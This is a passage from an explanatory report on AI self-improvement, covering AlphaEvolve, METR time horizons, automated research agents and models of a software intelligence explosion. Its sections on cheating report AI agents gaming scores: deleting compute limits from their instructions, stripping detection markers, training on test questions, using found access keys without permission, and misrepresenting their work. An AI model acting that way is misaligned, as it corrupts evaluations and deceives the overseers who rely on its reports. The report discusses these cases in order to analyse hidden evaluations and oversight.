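If the weights never change, the scaffold can presumably improve only so far. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) explicitly assumes that for any weights W there is a best quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. That limit may not be close. Below it, progress depends on which edits the agent can reach. Returns diminish if the set of reachable edits stays the same, but the slowdown can come much later if each improvement makes new edits possible, as a better search tool might.

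A scaffold that evolved with one model can also help a newer one. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the first and the best agents. The first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%, so a scaffold's value depends a good deal on the model it uses.

Changing the weights takes more computing power, and Zhang and colleagues left it for later work. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) describes a small-scale version. A language model writes candidate programs, an evolutionary search keeps the good ones, and further training on the results adjusts the model to propose better candidates. This improves the model that proposes the edits, but only by training it on the problem at hand. A new general-purpose model still needs a full training run, which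 moves the process from the fast loop of editing code to the slower loop of AI research.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve mostly works on other programs, some of which train and run the model inside it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the sections that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program. The system then repeats the following steps:

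1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with some other programs as inspiration.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt.
3. Have a Gemini model write edits to the marked sections.
4. Run the edited program through the scoring function, with cheap tests first and expensive ones only for versions that pass.
5. Store the program and its score. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one.

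AlphaEvolve gets most of its edits from a fast model and fewer, better ones from a stronger model. Scoring a single candidate program can take around 100 hours of computing time, which the system spreads over many machines. Results got worse when the developers switched off the evolutionary search and repeatedly gave the models the same starting program to improve. They also got worse when the system used only a small model, so AlphaEvolve should improve as the Gemini models it uses improve.

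One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The table shows what AlphaEvolve did for Google's own computing.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain in that part | Effect on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to data-centre machines | packs jobs more tightly | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
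| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| Attention code for running a model | 32% faster | no figure published |
| Code that prepares and finishes the attention step | 15% faster | no figure published |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | removes unneeded bits | none beyond what later design tools would have saved |

The scheduling problem is that a machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long that ranks machines for each job. Before installing the formula everywhere, Google tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used.

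The second row is about a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. This one splits a large matrix multiplication into tiles, and AlphaEvolve took days to find a better rule for the tile sizes. Novikov and colleagues say the same work used to take engineers several months, though Google DeepMind (2025) says weeks in its announcement. Either way, the saving in engineering time is much larger than the saving in training time.

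A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for what to keep in a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gains were probably bigger because Google's engineers had already tuned their own code heavily.

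Within about five months of the AlphaEvolve paper, the open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) had matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. This fits Robin Hanson's expectation that leaks and imitation would keep any one project from getting far ahead.

### Why a 1% gain does not compound

Suppose training a model takes 100 days, and a better kernel cuts this to 99. The next model of the same size will also take 99 days, not 98, because the kernel is already in use. Over ten training runs, the lab saves ten days out of a thousand. To cut the tenth run to about 90 days, it would have to find ten different 1% savings, one before each run.

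The time saved can go toward finding the next discovery, which could start a feedback loop. But unless returns increase, 1% more computing power brings at most about 1% more discoveries. In the time it would have taken to find one more improvement like the first, the laboratory now finds 1.01. Yudkowsky's k, the number of further improvements that each one leads to, is therefore only 0.01 over that period. Novikov and colleagues called the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and said the feedback loop for improving its next version takes months.

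The hardware also limits how much each part can improve. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so a kernel that runs at 50% of that peak can at most double in speed. After a 23% speedup, it runs at 61.5% of the peak and can speed up by at most another factor of 1.6. Speeding up one part has a smaller effect on the whole. A kernel that becomes 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Since Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, that kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

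A program can get past the limit on speed by doing less arithmetic. The new matrix method saves one multiplication in 49, or about 2%. A program can apply it repeatedly to larger matrices by splitting each one into a 4×4 grid of blocks, then splitting those blocks again. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of splitting save about 10% of the multiplications. The time saved could be a smaller percentage, or zero, because a chip also spends time on additions and on moving data.

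### Programs that cheat the score

A program that changes its own code to raise a score gets better at whatever the score measures, even when the score is flawed. In an early example, one of the EURISKO program's heuristics looked for other heuristics with a high worth and added its own name to the list of their creators. This raised its own worth, although it had discovered nothing.

Language models have found similar tricks. Zelikman and colleagues at first put the limits on computing time in the improver's instructions, and later versions of the improver deleted them. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring function used to detect such claims.

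Developers can make cheating harder by hiding some of the evaluation from the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes an agent called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite only if it also does well on a hidden evaluation. The *Hyperagents* experiments also hid the final test tasks, but an agent could still have gamed the tasks used during the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) is part of a line of work that tries to eliminate the evaluation step, and it cites a "Red Queen" Gödel machine whose evaluators evolve along with its agents. Neither approach removes the need for an outside check that the agents are improving.

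Kernels are among the safest targets because their speed is easy to measure and comparing them with the old code catches most errors. Google still had experts confirm that the new attention code was correct for every possible input. When results are harder to check, people do much of the work by designing the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

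Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bases an objection much like Walsh's on this dependence. He argues that models have improved at coding because a computer can check the results, and that the other abilities self-improvement needs may not improve in the same way. His argument doesn't establish how much of AI development a computer can check, but computers can evidently check a large part of the work on kernels, scheduling and circuits.

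### Can many small gains add up?

Total efficiency can keep rising even if the gains from each part are limited, because developers can keep finding new parts to improve. The 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues measured is equivalent to about 650 separate savings of 1%, or between nine and ten doublings. Someone studying a single technique in 2019 could have shown that it would soon stop yielding gains, but would have been wrong to expect the same of the total. A system that finds a 1% saving in days instead of months also makes it worthwhile to look in places engineers would have ignored.

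Tuning existing code could have supplied only a small part of a 700-fold gain. If the original code ran at 20% of a chip's peak, faster kernels could have contributed at most a factor of five. The remaining factor of 140 would have had to come from elsewhere, such as new model designs, training methods and data. New chips need new kernels, which gives a program like AlphaEvolve a steady supply of work, but much of that work only brings the new chip up to the efficiency the old one had already reached.

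Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might become very good at some kinds of optimization but not others, and that the others would then hold back the feedback loop. A new kernel can be tested in seconds, but a new training method may look good in a small model and fail in a large one, so somebody has to choose which experiments to run and decide how far to trust the results. Research agents that run whole experiments are meant to make these decisions, whereas in AlphaEvolve they are left to the person who writes the scoring function.

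## Automating machine-learning research

A research project involves many decisions that no scoring function can settle. The table lists the steps in a hypothetical project to test whether a model learns mathematics faster when it sees easy problems before hard ones.

| Step | In the example | What AI does in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Does the order of the problems matter? | Suggests many questions, from which people choose |
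| Designing the experiment | Train small models on sorted and on shuffled problems, with equal compute | Designs whole experiments if someone has fixed the goal |
| Writing code | Sort the data and change the training program | Writes most of it |
| Running and debugging | Start the runs and find out why one crashed | Does much of it, but some faults defeat it |
| Reading results | Is the difference larger than chance would produce? | Drafts the analysis, which people still need to check |
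| Deciding what next | Try a larger model, or drop the idea? | Sometimes suggests a better step than the researcher took |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

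### Code, runs and bugs

Anthropic gives each new model the exercise mentioned earlier, in which it speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A real training run is unlikely to speed up by a factor of 52, but the comparison between the models and the person is informative because they worked on the same code.

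AI agents have also become good at reproducing the results of published papers. In a test called CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

Debugging is more uneven. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude found the debugging option responsible by changing one setting at a time, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

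OpenAI's results vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Chan and colleagues cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in September. According to the card, the model failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

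Code that passes its tests may also be unusable. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. This hardly matters for a throwaway experiment, but a laboratory's main training program must stay understandable to whoever changes it next.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

In 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts on *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, each with a score to raise. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times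 faster than the experts, but they gained less from extra time. The agents used 2024 models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task closer to what laboratories do. Each agent gets a small language model that has been through its main training run but not the shorter rounds that make it useful. The agent has ten hours and one high-end chip to raise the model's score on a chosen test, and must find its own data and method. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. In one case, however, an agent trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version.

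The developers had far more time and compute than the agent, but they needed a model that was good at many things, while the agent could train for a single test. The result suggests that early-2026 agents could do narrow versions of this job well but would do the whole job poorly.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a simpler setup called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits a script that trains a small language model, then runs it for five minutes. It keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting unseen text, and otherwise discards it. Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a script he had already tuned by hand. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a larger model, where together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

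Only about one change in 35 was useful, so the method depends on trials that take little compute. It also depends on findings from small models holding for large ones. Karpathy checked this for a modest increase in size, but a laboratory preparing a training run that lasts months would need it to hold for a much larger increase.

Anthropic's experiment of April 2026 gave agents more freedom. Their problem came from AI safety: can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? If the strong model learns only from the weak one's answers, it may pick up the mistakes too. The researchers took the weak supervisor's own performance as the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers as the ceiling. They scored each method by

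share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared findings with one another, recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

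Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as much working time. The agents may therefore not have been better researchers per hour, though the result is just as useful to a laboratory that can buy agent time for $22 an hour. The winning approach also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

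### From an idea to a finished paper

A system called the AI Scientist attempts every step, including the choice of question. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes research ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new.
2. It writes code for an experiment, runs it, and repairs the code when it fails.
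3. It tries several variations and continues from the most promising ones.
4. It plots the results and writes a paper.
5. An automated reviewer scores the paper.

The researchers submitted three of the AI system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored well enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a particular way of training networks did not help as hoped.

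The experiment shows that a program can carry out a research project from start to finish, but it is much weaker evidence that the projects are good. People picked the three papers from a larger number, and the researchers thought none of them would meet the main conference's standard. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can be more lenient.

### How long a task AI can finish

All these experiments measure success differently. METR puts tasks on a common scale by asking how long each would take a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

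1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable attempts.
2. The AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

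A horizon of two hours refers to how long people take on a task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

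OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test still had too few long tasks, even though METR (2026) had just increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with 16 hours being the most its tasks could reliably measure.

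The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. It has grown faster among models released since 2024. Anthropic puts the doubling time for these models at four months, *METR Time Horizons* at about three and a half, and Chan and colleagues at about three. Chan and colleagues note that if this pace continued, AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That date depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon would reach about 1,450 hours, or eight months of full-time work, by June 2028 if it doubled every four months, but only 210 hours, or five weeks, if it doubled every seven.

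*METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Laboratories had recently put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, laboratories can't keep increasing the compute they give it so quickly.

Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more. For instance, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

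Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as those taking thirty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A run of quick doublings below 30 minutes would be weak evidence of the pace above it.

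METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. Each is self-contained, with a result that a computer can check, and the people who set the completion times had not worked on the project before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

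Those figures are consistent with OpenAI's own success rates, though they look very short beside them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If we fit METR's curve to the October rates, taking three hours and six hours as typical lengths, it reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at roughly a quarter of an hour. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents can complete many long tasks and still fail surprisingly often on short ones.

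This weakens any forecast that infers automated research directly from METR's horizon, but it doesn't show that agents are 33 times worse than METR found. Even a perfect agent would fail some research tasks, because the idea being tested doesn't work. People also choose which tasks to delegate, and The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. Better choices could account for part of the improvement.

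In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new measurements include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

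### Cheating and false reports

An agent can also finish a research task by faking the result. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained their model on the test questions. Others downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. METR searches its own runs for similar tricks, and people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon.

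Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite the 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra and a study of agent reliability. Such failures do more damage in research than in ordinary programming. In the mathematics example, an agent that let test problems slip into the training data might report that putting easy problems first works very well. The laboratory could then use weeks of compute on a larger version of the experiment.

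A hidden test would catch that trick, but not an agent that ran ten inconclusive comparisons and described only the best one. Honest mistakes also take time to find. In October, a day after publishing three mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, OpenAI withdrew them because of a sign error. Anthropic has found that code review now slows its engineers, because agents write code faster than people can read it.

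### Judging what is worth doing

Choosing a question and deciding what to do next are harder to test than coding, because the right answer may not be known for months. Anthropic avoided the wait by using 129 past moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave several models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, then compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It rated the model's proposal better in 51% of comparisons for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

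The researchers' choices in this set were known to be poor. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better in only about 20% of them. Mythos Preview would therefore be useful as a second opinion for someone who is stuck. The test did not measure how often researchers choose poorly, so it does not show whether the model would do better than a researcher over a whole project.

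For its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means coming up with something valuable from scratch, while Anthropic's test required only the next step in a project already under way.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, had performed better in experiments. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and let it search for related papers. On pairs about language processing, the model was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Over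 the full test of 1,585 pairs, the model was right 77% of the time. On unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data, it was right 63.6% of the time.

Predicting a result and designing a useful evaluation are different skills. An idea can beat its rival on a benchmark and still not be worth pursuing, and METR relied on its staff's opinions, whereas Wen and colleagues had experimental results. Training made a great difference to prediction, since the untrained o3 did no better than chance even with the same search tool. Models can apparently learn some research judgement from a few thousand examples with known outcomes. Laboratories produce such examples whenever they run experiments, so their models may soon get good at predicting which experiment will work. They have no comparable supply of examples showing which questions matter, because that can take years to become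 clear and people may still disagree.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement need not hold AI back much. It says that great ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This plausibly describes how researchers spend their time. But even if judgement takes only 5% of that time, it can determine whether the other 95% is wasted, particularly when each experiment uses scarce chips.

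Opinion inside OpenAI is already shifting. Researchers there criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

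### What full automation would supply

If AI could do every step as well as an expert, the size of a laboratory's research staff would depend on its chips. Chan and colleagues estimate how large it could be. They measure an AI's output in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In *RE-Bench* runs of up to eight hours, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

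10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way in the number of tokens per working day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The figure measures output in working days, not the number of model copies. If each copy produced 100 tokens a second around the clock, about 1.2 million copies would run at once, and each would do the work of 17 people.

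The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much compute to run as today's systems, which could easily be wrong. The models in *RE-Bench* scored below human experts over eight hours, so the work they did with 500,000 tokens was worth somewhat less than an expert's working day. An AI that reached expert level by reasoning for much longer might need 100 times as many tokens, which would cut the central estimate to 200,000. The calculation also gives all of OpenAI's inference compute to research and none to customers. If research got only 1% and each working day also took 100 times the tokens, the workforce would shrink to 2,000, which is no more than the companies have now. Either change alone would still leave it far larger than any existing research staff.

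The AI workforce could also grow without any new chips, because models of a given ability get cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware but largely because of better software. If software alone delivered gains in that range, the same chips could support 100 times as many AI researchers within eight months to just over two years, while the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

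## When software progress would accelerate by itself

Software progress may not accelerate even if each improvement enlarges the AI workforce, because later improvements usually take more work to find, and the work required can grow faster than the workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

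Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows down although the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The next doubling then takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting shorter. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

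### The growth equation

Economists describe this kind of race with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more progress, the elasticity is 0.5. When an output equals an input raised to some power, the elasticity is that power, so with an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the staff to double its progress.

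Most work on this question uses a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. In practice, A is usually algorithmic efficiency. The equation leaves out compute and data, either of which could also limit progress.

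The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of researchers working at once. Economists usually expect it to be below one, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 62%.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer if we divide both sides of the equation by A:

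growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β were zero, a fixed-size staff could improve its software by the same percentage every year. If β is one, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality, for example from 40% to 20% and then to 10%.

Software has in fact improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of AI researchers has grown. In the equation, a steady rate requires E^λ and A^β to grow equally fast, so that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

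r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from research done by humans, before any AI has taken over the work.

### What automation changes

If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour depends on the quality of the software. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could work. When a model of a given ability needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When it needs half as much compute to train, the laboratory can train a more capable model instead. They then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, although they call this assumption questionable. In both cases E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

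growth rate of A = (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. λ is larger than β exactly when r is above one, which is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration under full automation, provided nothing else holds research back. In Forethought's example, r is about 0.6 when the number of papers triples with each doubling and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

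*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) uses r for a different exponent, so its values of r can't be compared with the ones here.

### An accelerating case and a fading one

Chan and colleagues consider a case where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.

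To find when progress is ten times as fast as at the start, we need the number of doublings n for which 2^(0.39n) = 10. It is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A modest change in the exponents makes progress slow down instead of speeding up. With λ = 0.9 and β = 1, r is 0.9, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.1), and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The table compares the two cases.

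| Doublings completed | Software quality (start = 1) | Months elapsed, r = 1.39 | Months elapsed, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 14.1 | 26.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 16.1 | 39.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 54.3 |

In the fading case, progress slows gradually and is still at about 54% of its original pace after four and a half years. A value of r slightly below one would therefore prevent acceleration without stopping progress.

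Progress could be very fast for a while even with a lower r, if automation began with a large jump in the amount of research labour. Forethought gives the example of a laboratory where this jump cuts the doubling time to one month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so these five doublings improve the software about thirtyfold in less than a year. The first three take about four months, while at today's pace they would take more than a year.

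Chan and colleagues' example has no such jump, because it starts from today's pace. Its timing also depends directly on how long the first doubling takes. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the GPT-2 comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the first doubling takes about nine months and the tenfold pace arrives after nearly three years. If the first doubling takes one month, the tenfold pace arrives after four months.

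The equation also can't hold forever, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months, as in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster processors. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one as software approaches physical limits.

### Why a λ of 1.40 is suspicious

If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. This conflicts with the usual assumption that researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The value could be correct if researchers helped one another more than they hindered one another, but it more likely reflects poor data.

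Chan and colleagues got their exponents by averaging estimates for three areas of AI research from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above one unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the data show only how fast one grows relative to the other, so exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 fit exactly as well as 0.70 and 0.505.

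The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents. The next table holds r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months while varying λ.

| λ | β | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 17 | 32 months |

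Even if parallel researchers never duplicated any work, so that λ was one, reaching the tenfold pace would take about two years. With λ at 0.7, the software would also have to become about 130,000 times better before reaching that pace, instead of about 360 times, so it would be more likely to hit a limit first. The 17-month figure is therefore probably too short, even if Chan and colleagues have the right value of r.

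### Estimating r from past research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares ways of estimating r. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. Better methods fit the whole equation to the data and allow for random ups and downs. When data is scarce, researchers can combine it with a prior guess about the exponents to get a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

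They applied these methods to five areas of software, with the results below. The interval for chess follows from their standard error of 0.15.

| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

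Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above one. Chess has the best data, because anyone can play successive versions of an engine against each other and measure how much computing time each needs to play equally well. It also has the lowest estimate, which counts against an explosion, though a chess engine is a poor stand-in for a language model.

Forethought gives most weight to the computer vision estimate and adds a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm has improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought argues that training efficiency misses some of the progress. Better scaffolds and extra training after the main run might double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Its best guess is an r of 1 to 4, cut to 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory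 with fixed hardware, and both ranges depend at least as much on judgement as on measurement.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by published papers. Their central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. The language model estimate looks like good evidence for acceleration, since its whole interval is above one.

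But they also tried a different measure of effort for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. In continuous growth rates, OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, so we can weight the inputs accordingly:

r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

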